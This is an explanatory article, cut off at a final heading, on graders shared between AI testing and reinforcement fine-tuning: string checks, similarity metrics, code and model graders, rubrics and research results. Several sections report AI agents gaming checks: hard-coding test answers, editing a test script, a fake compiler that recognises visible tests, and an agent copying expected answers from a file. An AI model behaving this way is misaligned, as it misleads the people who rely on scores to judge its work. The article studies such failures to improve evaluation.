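# Graders for AI applications: using the same automatic evaluators for training and for testing

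## What a grader is and how one grader comes to do two jobs

A grader is a procedure that takes the output of an AI system and returns a score or a label. Some graders are a few lines of ordinary code, and others are language models with written instructions for scoring. Developers use graders to test applications that run on language models, such as a customer-support assistant or a tool that pulls figures out of invoices. They also use graders, often the same ones, to train the models inside those applications.

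OpenAI's guide to Evals, its hosted testing service, uses the example of a help desk that wants a model to sort incoming tickets into Hardware, Software or Other. One ticket reads "My monitor won't turn on!" A person has labelled it "Hardware", and that label is the reference answer, a known good answer that the developer stores with the question. If the model replies "Hardware", the grader compares the two strings and returns 1 because they are identical. It would return 0 for "Software". It would also return 0 for "hardware", because the comparison is case-sensitive.

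A test set is a collection of such items that a team keeps for measurement. OpenAI's sample file has three: the monitor, a user who cannot quit the text editor vim (Software), and someone asking for the best restaurants in Cleveland (Other). The model answers each one, the grader scores each answer, and the average score is the test result, so two correct labels out of three give 0.67. The team uses this result when deciding whether to change a prompt or switch to a newer model.

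The same score can also be used in training, without anyone writing a second definition of a good answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model answers training prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is its reward. Suppose the policy answers the monitor ticket four times, with "Hardware" twice, "Software" once and "This is a hardware problem" once. Each "Hardware" gets a reward of 1 and the other two answers get 0, so training pushes the policy towards the bare word "Hardware".

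A little notation shows how close the two uses are. Write g(y, c) for the score that the grader gives to output y in context c, where the context includes the reference answer. The test result over N items is

(1/N) × [g(y₁, c₁) + g(y₂, c₂) + … + g(y_N, c_N)].

Reinforcement fine-tuning tries to raise the expected value of g(y, c) over the training prompts. If the test items come from the same stream of tickets as the training prompts, the test result estimates that same expected value.

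### One function for both uses

The same grader can be used for both testing and training because both need only a function that takes an output and its context and returns a score. Neither depends on how the function computes that score.

OpenAI's *Graders* sets out a single format on this basis. A grader in that format refers to its inputs by two prefixes, "item" and "sample". Fields under "item" come from the data. During a test the service fills them from a row of the test file, and during fine-tuning it fills them from a row of the training file. Fields under "sample" come from the model and hold the text of its reply, along with any structured data, audio or calls to outside tools. A developer who prefers code to a ready-made comparison writes a function with exactly those two arguments. For the help desk it could be this short:

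```python
def grade(sample, item):
    return 1.0 if sample["output_text"] == item["correct_label"] else 0.0
```

Nothing in those two lines depends on whether a test or a training run has called them.

The overlap in OpenAI's format is not quite complete. One similarity measure, which compares texts by their numerical representations, is available only for tests. Multigraders, which combine several scores by a formula, are available only for reinforcement fine-tuning, because training needs one number per answer. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how to weigh accuracy against completeness, whereas a test report can list the two scores side by side and leave the weighing to the reader. Tests also tend to turn a score into a pass or a fail at some threshold. For training, OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, so that the optimiser can detect which changes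 helped.

Grader errors also have different effects in testing and training. If a Python grader crashes, OpenAI's service records a 0. A developer running a test loses one item, but can find and rerun it. During training, the 0 signals that the answer was bad, even if it was fine.

### Why teams want one grader

The simplest reason to use one grader for both training and testing is that the team defines quality only once. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) gives companies three steps: specify what a great result is, measure against it, and improve. With a shared grader, all three steps use the same definition. With two graders, the definitions can diverge. If the help desk's training grader accepted any reply that contained the right word, but its test grader accepted only the word by itself, the policy could earn full reward for chatty sentences in training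 and then fail the test every time it wrote one.

Using the same grader for training and testing also saves work. A string comparison takes a minute to write, but a good model grader takes expert time. OpenAI advises developers to prepare detailed task prompts, collect answers of differing quality from models and human experts, and attach correct grades to them. It also recommends checking that the grader ranks the answers as the experts do, and adding cases that the grader gets wrong to the collection as they are found. For reinforcement fine-tuning, Microsoft (2026) calls the grader the primary driver of success and tells developers to spend disproportionate effort on it.

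Using the same grader for both jobs also lets a team learn about training from a test. Microsoft advises optimizing the system prompt and running a baseline evaluation on 10 to 100 examples before any training. When the test grader is also the training grader, the baseline is the policy's starting reward, and the low-scoring items are where reward can still rise. The baseline can also give a team reason not to start training, because the policy has little to learn from if nearly every answer scores 0 or nearly every answer scores 1. Fireworks AI, another provider of training services, tells customers to check on a small sample that an evaluator's scores vary before they launch a job.

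These are good arguments about convenience and consistency, but they are not evidence that the grader is right. If a shared grader has a flaw, that flaw affects both the training signal and the measurement of the result.

### Services and toolkits in late 2026

OpenAI is withdrawing the products that used its shared format. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 3 June 2026 as the date the company announced the end of the Evals platform. Existing tests were to become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and programming interface were to shut down on 30 November. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, cited that schedule on 1 December, but this does not confirm that the shutdown took place. Gonzales also warns teams that have not moved that a test that never ran is harder to notice than one that failed, especially if the release pipeline still reports success.

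OpenAI is closing fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it blocked organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 active customers will not be able to create new fine-tuning jobs, but the models they have trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

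For testing, OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that runs tests from a configuration file on the developer's own machine or in an automated release process. OpenAI (2026) had announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo. Customers following the migration guide rebuild their graders by hand as Promptfoo "assertions". OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ in Promptfoo and that developers should validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a language model. The guide covers only testing, so a help desk that had used one OpenAI grader for both testing and training would keep a copy for tests but, after January, would have no self-serve OpenAI training job that could use the other copy.

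Fireworks AI has made a similar change. It no longer accepts new jobs in its managed reinforcement fine-tuning service and instead directs customers to an interface for building their own training loops.

Microsoft still documents graders for both testing and training in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* offers string checks, text similarity and scoring by a language model for tests, and *Reinforcement fine-tuning* offers the same three as sources of reward. Moving a grader from testing to training takes a small edit, because Microsoft's testing examples read the model's reply from a stored row of data, under "item", while its training examples read a fresh reply, under "sample". Only the testing page includes a grader that assigns one of a set of labels. Microsoft offers training generally for the older o4-mini model and by invitation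 for GPT-5. The testing graders use the OpenAI Evals API, so Foundry customers have reason to watch for changes to it.

Foundry also runs tests during training. In August 2025, GinaLee (2025) announced for Microsoft a preview feature that automatically evaluates each checkpoint, so that a developer can follow progress and stop training early. In November 2026, Microsoft also began using evaluations in an optimiser, still in preview, that proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and choice of model (InfoQ, *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents*, 2026). Choosing the best-scoring instructions from many candidates optimises an application for the grader, even if nobody changes the model's weights.

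In open toolkits, training and testing can share the same grader code. In NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, a function called verify() receives the finished attempt and returns a reward. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge* defines the policy as the model "being trained/evaluated", which allows either use. Its worked example concerns models that refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Linux process. A second language model decides whether the policy helped or refused, and verify() turns the verdict into 1 or 0, or into 0.5 if the verdict is unreadable. A developer can run this on five sample items without training the model and use the rewards as test scores.

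For a team choosing a grading setup now, the grading function and the labelled examples behind it are the parts worth owning. OpenAI's customers are discovering the drawbacks of keeping both in one vendor's configuration.

### Two research communities, one kind of object

Researchers have kept the two uses further apart than software companies have. One community studies reward models, which score outputs to train a system, while another studies evaluation metrics, which score outputs to monitor one. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two groups are building the same kind of object. Reward models and metrics both measure the quality of generated content, both are meant to agree with human raters, and both pick up spurious cues.

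The separation is fairly recent. By 2016 researchers were training translation systems directly on metrics that count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, and work on image captions and summaries followed. The systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well, and metrics that compare meaning later reduced the problem. Research on learning from human preferences then developed largely separately. Gehrmann notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on such preferences, does not cite the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation or evaluate its reward model.

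To measure the gap, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cite by keywords in titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models were to other work on rewards. The exact percentages are not very reliable because the sorting is crude. The word "policy" in an abstract, for example, was enough to count a cited work as reward research. But the pattern held across the years, and the journals and conferences that each field cites also suggest a gap.

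Gehrmann also ran two small experiments to see whether the fields could learn from each other. One tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark designed for reward models. The task was to pick which of two translations human raters had scored higher, using pairs that were hard to tell apart. On translations into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. On translations into German, it scored 68% against GPT-4o's 61%, one point behind the best model. On translations into English, it scored only 59%, while GPT-4o scored 71% on those from German and 77% on those from Chinese. An older, specialized metric therefore beat the large models on some translations. Nobody had checked this before because the benchmark's creators had not included a translation metric.

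In the other experiment, Gehrmann prompted several language models to judge whether a summary was attributable to its source article, using 7,793 examples with human labels. The models' judgments had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human labels, while a metric trained for the task reached 0.59. Unlike the prompted models, the metric had the advantage of training on similar data, and Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks in the annotation may explain some of the gap. Other researchers have found that language models came out ahead in similar comparisons. The result is still a reason to look for an existing metric before writing a new grader.

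Gehrmann recommends that the fields share their methods but stay separate, and says that neither kind of scorer can replace the other. The reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The help desk's grader has this problem. Before training, a result of 0.67 describes a model that nobody has adjusted to score well with the grader. Suppose the result after training is 0.95, on tickets the policy has never seen. The policy can't have memorised the answers to new tickets, but the grader makes the same mistakes on them as on old ones. Some of the gain may come from better sorting, and some from a habit of writing "Hardware" with a capital letter. In worse cases, OpenAI warns, a policy can score highly with a model grader and poorly with human experts.

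## Graders written as code

A programmatic grader is a grader written as ordinary code. The simplest kind is a string comparison, like the help desk's. Others check more of the output, and some run a program or inspect a database after an agent has finished with it. All of them pass some wrong outputs, and what the code checks determines which ones.

### Matching strings

Besides the exact comparison that the help desk used, OpenAI's string check can test whether the reply differs from the reference answer or contains it, with or without matching case. Each test returns 1 or 0. An exact match passes a wrong answer only if the reference is wrong. The containment test is looser. If the reference is "Hardware", it passes "This is not a Hardware problem" and a reply that lists all three labels. If the reference is 30, it also passes 130.

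Answer-matching code rejects right answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. For example, it may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", because the strings differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used for reinforcement learning. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58% of correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these wrong rejections to ordinary words in the reply or reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that the problem grows as models improve.

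A team can reduce such misses by cleaning up both strings before comparing them, for instance by removing punctuation and converting fractions to decimals. But a looser comparison can also accept wrong answers. One mathematics checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

### Measuring similarity

A similarity grader takes the same two strings but returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Fuzzy matching compares characters. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and word sequences that the texts share. Embedding cosine uses a model to turn each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and measures the angle between the vectors.

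Suppose a support assistant has to state a shop's refund terms, and the reference answer is "Customers can request a refund within 30 days of purchase". One reply is identical except that the period is 60 days. Another is "You have 30 days after buying to get your money back", which is correct.

ROUGE-L, in the form that *Re2* (2025) gives, starts from L, the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reply has m words and the reference has n, then

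precision P = L/m, recall R = L/n, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The wrong reply shares nine of its ten words with the ten-word reference, so its precision and recall are both 0.9 and its score is 0.90. The correct reply has eleven words and shares only "30 days" with the reference, so its precision is 2/11, its recall is 2/10, and its score is 0.19.

BLEU gives the same ranking. It calculates the shares of the reply's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then multiplies the geometric mean of these four shares by a penalty for short replies. For the wrong reply, the shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, there is no penalty, and the score is 0.66. The correct reply shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so it scores 0 unless the software smooths the counts. On either measure, any threshold low enough to pass the correct reply also passes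 the wrong one. Character matching doesn't help either, because the wrong reply differs from the reference in only one of 57 characters.

Graders that compare embeddings can fail in the same way, even though embeddings are meant to capture meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a deployed check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and approves it if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it approved them all. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changes of quantity, like the one in the refund example, were among the types the check handled worst. Frias also tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, an open-source toolkit, at its default threshold. It accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the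 embedding model.

Frias's test sets have only ten pairs in each category, labeled by a single annotator. The better embedding models could also tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. In practice they rarely do, because people reverse an instruction by changing a word and paraphrase it by changing most of them. A similarity score can be used to allow for a misspelled name, but for the refund terms a team would do better to extract the number of days and compare it exactly.

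### Fields, rules and custom functions

Comparing exact values is easier when the model returns structured data, such as a JSON record with a named field for each item on an invoice. A schema check passes a record if every required field is present and has the right type. It would pass a record that gives the total as 4,100 instead of 1,400, because both are numbers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the highest share of correct values was 83.0% for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that forcing small models to follow a schema produced more valid records but shifted the errors into the values, where a schema check can miss them.

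Field checks also compare the values, each by its own rule. OpenAI's example is a record with a name and an email address. The grader scores the name by fuzzy matching and the address by exact match, then returns the average. A record with a perfect name and a wrong address gets 0.5. This partial credit may be useful in training, but in a real application, an email sent to that address would go to the wrong person.

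A custom function can run any calculation on the output and its context. For an invoice, it could add up the line items and compare the sum with the stated total, without needing a reference answer. It can give wrong results if the programmer left something out. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes graders built from rulebooks that organisations had already written as executable code. An outdated copy with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 cases.

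### Running programs and inspecting results

Unit tests can grade output that is itself a program. Each test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one, and the grader returns a pass or the share of tests passed. Unlike a text comparison, unit tests can pass two programs written in very different ways. But a faulty program also passes if its faults affect only untested inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests for HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python problems, 80-fold lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. In another study they cite, an automated attacker looked for wrong repairs to real software that would still pass the project's tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

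When an agent acts on other systems, a grader can use a state check, which compares the database or files at the end of the task with the expected result. This can catch false claims in the transcript, such as the agent saying it cancelled a booking that still exists. But a state check misses errors that don't change the final state, such as cancelling the right booking without verifying the customer's identity or making false statements to the customer.

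Graders that check files can miss serious errors. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested programmatic graders for office work at the data company Scale AI. Coding models had written 603 of them, and every one gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks, and none of the graders failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13 an individual check caught the error, but the total score, averaged across all the checks, fell by no more than 10.7%. Shi and colleagues recommend running this kind of corruption test on every new grader and using gates, which are checks that an output must pass before any other grade counts.

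### What code offers to testing and training

One practical advantage of graders written as code is that they give identical outputs the same score, provided they don't depend on the clock or on random numbers. When Shi and colleagues gave their model grader three identical copies of one output, it returned 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the programmatic grader gave all three the same score. Variation like this can be mistaken for a difference between two versions of an application during testing, and it means that identical answers get different rewards during training.

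Code graders are also cheap and fast because they don't call a language model. This matters most in training, which may require scoring many thousands of attempts. However, a large test suite can take minutes to run. OpenAI's service stops a Python grader after two minutes, limits it to 2 GB of memory and gives it no network access.

Persuasive wording in a reply can't change the result of a string comparison, but a team still has to keep the grader and its reference answers out of the agent's reach. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to write two financial risk reports. It found the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word, and its output passed.

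OpenAI records a score of 0 when a grader crashes. This can penalise good answers and, if scores go below 0, reward bad ones. If bad answers got −1, a policy could score higher by producing output that crashed the grader.

Code can be very accurate on the outputs it can check. *Reveree* (2026), a benchmark for agents that reverse-engineer software, uses fixed rules to grade some stages of a task and a model to grade others. Human checkers agreed with all 60 of the rule-based verdicts they examined and with 53 of 60 from the model. But code can often check only a narrow range of outputs. *ShellBench* (2026) covers 100 everyday requests to agents, and only ten had outputs that code could verify. The rest produced notes, replies or edited files, so the benchmark used a model grader.

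### Four ways to score the same conversations

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared code graders with model graders on the same set of conversations. The conversations came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and can change records in a database. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each ran 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four arrangements of safeguards, producing 2,160 conversations.

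Im scored every episode in four ways. The benchmark's own code compared the final database and the required actions with the expected ones. GPT-4.1 mini read the transcript and graded it pass or fail, first without the company's written policy and then with it. The fourth scorer was a small rule that compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one took place. If a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids and the agent cancels anyway, the rule reports a forbidden write.

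Without the written rules, the model grader gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. When the two disagreed, the model grader was almost always more lenient, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. Its consistency didn't show that it was accurate, because it made the same mistakes each time.

To find out which scorer was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic scores. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the rules, and been right to change or not change the database. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes. The small rule caught all 11, but the model grader passed 10 or 11 of them, whether or not it had the rules and even when Im gave it the full transcript instead of a shortened one.

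Im also tried stronger model graders on the 120 episodes. The table gives the results with full transcripts. Im weighted the agreement figures to represent all 2,160 episodes.

| Grader | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with rules | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
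| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with rules | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with rules | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Small rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, did better without the company's rules. With them, it caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged entirely correct. Its verdicts cost about three cents each, so scoring 100,000 attempts in a training run would cost roughly $2,900.

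The small rule's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the rule could not have missed a forbidden write. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if people rejected the agent's decision and a change had occurred where the benchmark expected none, and the rule tests for exactly that second condition. A harder test is the full set of 53 episodes in which people thought the decision about changing the database was wrong. The rule caught 24, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and the GPT-4.1 mini graders caught between 6 and 9. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the agent made a change that the task called for but got its content or timing wrong.

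The rule also requires someone to specify for each task whether a change should happen, which is information the model graders did not have. Tau2-bench includes this information, but the operators of a live service would have to work it out for each type of request, and for many requests the answer depends on the customer's circumstances.

No grader did well at judging whether the agent had followed the rules. Answering "yes" every time would have agreed with the human labels on 68.8% of episodes, and none of the graders beat that. The two people often disagreed on this question, even after a meeting to clarify it. Im cites an earlier study of the same airline tasks, which found hidden violations in 8 to 17% of the actions that changed data, even though the final database was correct.

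The safeguards in Im's experiment show how a flaw in ordinary code can make a model judge wrongly. Agents made forbidden writes in 11.1% of episodes without the safeguards, and adding them did not reduce that rate by a statistically significant amount. One safeguard had a model review each change before it took effect, but the surrounding code cut the evidence to 800 characters per message. In one episode, the order's status came at character 950, so the reviewer never saw it. The reviewer rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status.

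The exact percentages may not hold in other settings. Im used two kinds of customer service, models from one company and agents that were well over a year old, and the most striking comparison rests on 11 episodes. Both labellers came from the same firm. Still, the model graders were lenient towards forbidden writes across several prompts and models, while code that inspected the database was not.

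### Passing the tests without doing the task

Code has the opposite weakness when an agent can aim to pass the checks instead of doing the task. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with most of the tests and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit all these files. The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem and looked for reward hacking, which means raising a score without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

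Such cheating was rare on the 145 well-posed problems. OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to particular tests into its program once, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times. Google's Gemini CLI never did, though it altered the testing script once. The other nine problems had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. On these, Codex wrote in answers to particular tests on four problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. An unfair grader can thus encourage the cheating a team wants to prevent.

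The held-out tests detected shortcuts imperfectly. Nine solutions to the well-posed problems passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but four of these were honest attempts that had missed a case or run too slowly. Three of Claude Code's solutions used shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general, yet passed every test, including the held-out ones.

Model graders, which read the problem and the final program to decide whether the solution was legitimate, did better. On the well-posed problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors that the researchers could find, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the faulty problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases. The evidence is thin, because there were only 12 confirmed cases and people did not review most of the solutions that no detector flagged. Gabor and colleagues note that model graders have done worse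 on larger codebases. In Im's study, the graders had to reconstruct events from a long conversation, whereas here the evidence was in a short program.

In larger projects, code can more easily pass the tests without doing the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might check both in one query.

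Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together.

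Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but reward hacking doesn't account for all of it. Hidden tests that combine features are harder, so an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on them. The researchers found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare. The clearest one was a supposed compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%. The search procedure selected candidates by their visible score, so it kept the fake. Nobody had trained the model on these tests, so selection alone was enough to favour the exploit.

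Adding tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25. They also examined a compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, using an established suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed the entire suite but scored 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests. The established suite contained only valid programs, and most of the compiler's failures on the hidden tests were on invalid programs that it compiled when it should have rejected them.

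## Graders that are language models

A model grader is a prompted or fine-tuned language model that scores another model's output. It can mark "You have 30 days after buying to get your money back" as a correct statement of the shop's refund terms, even though word-matching measures scored that reply far below one with the wrong number of days. But the grader generates its verdict as text, so it can make errors that a string comparison can't.

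### One call, step by step

The program running the test or training job builds a prompt, sends it to the grader and turns the reply into a number. The prompt contains instructions, the original question, the output to grade and the required form of the reply. It may also contain a reference answer.

In OpenAI's score grader, the developer writes these parts as chat messages with placeholders for the item and the sample. Under OpenAI's sample instructions, an answer gets 1 if it matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. For the refund terms, a grader following these instructions would give the correct paraphrase 0.5, and might give the same score to the reply that says 60 days, which is also somewhat similar to the reference. Better instructions would require the grader to check the number of days.

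The grader returns a "result", which is the score, and a list of "steps", in which the model can reason. Each step has a description and a conclusion. If the result falls outside the range the developer has set, the service moves it to the nearest limit, so 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1. If the result isn't a number, the score is 0.

NVIDIA's grader for needless refusals returns a label instead. Its prompt calls for an analysis and then, on a new line, the word COMPLIED or REFUSED in double square brackets. The code searches the reply for both labels and uses whichever appears first, so it could misread a reply whose analysis mentions one label before the final verdict gives the other. NVIDIA warns that reasoning text mixed into the reply can cause parsing failures, and advises developers to remove it first.

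The score assigned when the grader's reply is unreadable matters most in training. NVIDIA assigns 0.5, both in this case and when the call fails. That is higher than the score for a refusal, so a policy that often refused could raise its score by writing something that made the grader's reply unreadable. OpenAI's default of 0 avoids this, but it penalizes good answers when the grader's reply is unreadable, just as they are penalized when a code grader crashes.

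### Scores, labels, comparisons and rubrics

A label is easy to interpret and to compare with a person's verdict, but it can't give training the gradual signal that OpenAI recommends. A numeric score can, if the grader uses the full range of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on replies to 5,000 prompts and found that ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale.

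One way to get more from a numeric scale is to use the probabilities behind the score. Before a language model writes "4", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "3" and "5". The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities:

E = Σ s × p(s).

Suppose the grader's most likely score for two replies is 4, with a probability of 0.6 each time. For the first reply, the remaining probability is 0.3 on a score of 5 and 0.1 on 3, so the expected score is 4.2. For the second, it is 0.3 on 3 and 0.1 on 2, so the expected score is 3.5. The printed score would be 4 for both. Calculating the expected score requires a model whose provider reveals these probabilities, and the program has to rescale them to add up to 1 because some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores.

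In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two outputs and picks the better one. This works for choosing between two versions of an application, but it doesn't show whether either version is good enough to release. It also takes more calls, since comparing every pair among four answers takes six, or twelve if the program runs each pair in both orders.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt or task, each of which the grader judges as met or not met. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

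R = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant how to return a kettle. The rubric gives 4 points for stating the 30-day limit, 3 for explaining how to start the return, 2 for asking for the order number and 1 for a polite tone. A reply that gives the limit as 60 days but meets the other criteria gets (3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.6. A polite reply that gives only the right limit gets (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5, so the reply that misinforms the customer scores higher. Making the first criterion a gate would fix this, because the 60-day reply would then score 0.

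A program can have the model grade all the criteria in one call or make a separate call for each, as one of NVIDIA's environments does. Rubrics make it easier to see why an output lost points, but a policy can learn to satisfy the criteria without improving the answer.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A grader can give one reply the higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often scores and comparisons conflicted on 10,800 pairs of replies to general questions. They counted any difference in result, including pairs with equal scores but a winner in the comparison. The conflict rate was 28.0% for GPT-4o and 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B.

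The researchers then had the graders score on a 100-point scale and calculated expected scores from the score probabilities. Conflicts fell to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama. Part of this drop occurs because whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often tie and expected scores rarely do. G-Eval, an earlier method that also uses these probabilities, did almost as well, with 23.2% and 15.8%.

Comparisons can also contradict each other. A grader may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or call A and B equal and B and C equal but still prefer A to C. GPT-4o produced at least one such contradiction in 24.3% of sets of five replies. Most involved ties. The standard method asks for each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the answers differ. Wang and colleagues instead added up the probabilities from both orders and chose the likeliest outcome, which cut the figure to 6.0%. Agreement with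 the human-reviewed answers improved much less, from 78.7% to 81.5%.

Wang and colleagues also used both kinds of score to choose preferred answers for training Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's 20.9% of the time when training used the five-point scale, and 24.2% when it used the 100-point expected score. After a correction for answer length, the figures were 19.1% and 20.5%, which suggests that longer answers accounted for over half of the 100-point score's apparent advantage. All the graders in these experiments are now at least two generations old.

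### What a reference answer changes

A grader that is given a reference answer has to decide whether the response agrees with it. Otherwise, it has to work out whether the response is right, which may be as hard as the original task.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested this with 755 questions about a type of solar cell. They calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 experimental devices, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Three graders then judged the answers, given either the answer key, the passages and database results the answering system had retrieved, or only the question and answer.

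| Grader | What it received besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% |
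| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without the answer key, both Qwen graders ranked the worst system first, which answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. Its estimate of overall accuracy, 23.0%, was close to the true figure, partly because it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. For the one system that queried the database, it accepted 46.6% of wrong answers and estimated accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%.

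These questions are an extreme case, since nobody can check a median over hundreds of devices by reading a short answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found that graders gave too much credit to wrong answers, on different material and in three languages. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human judgments on a subset. They recommend comparing a grader's verdicts with and without references on a sample before using it without references.

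A reference can also make grading worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that references helped on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable. Giving the grader the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. For summaries and answers based on documents, the grader needs the source. In one example, an assistant said its documents didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range. Without the documents, the grader found nothing wrong with this cautious reply in three attempts. It caught the error when it was also given the documents. The study comes from a company, Hosho, and most of its numerical predictions failed, but the researchers report those failures in full.

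### Making the grader answer first

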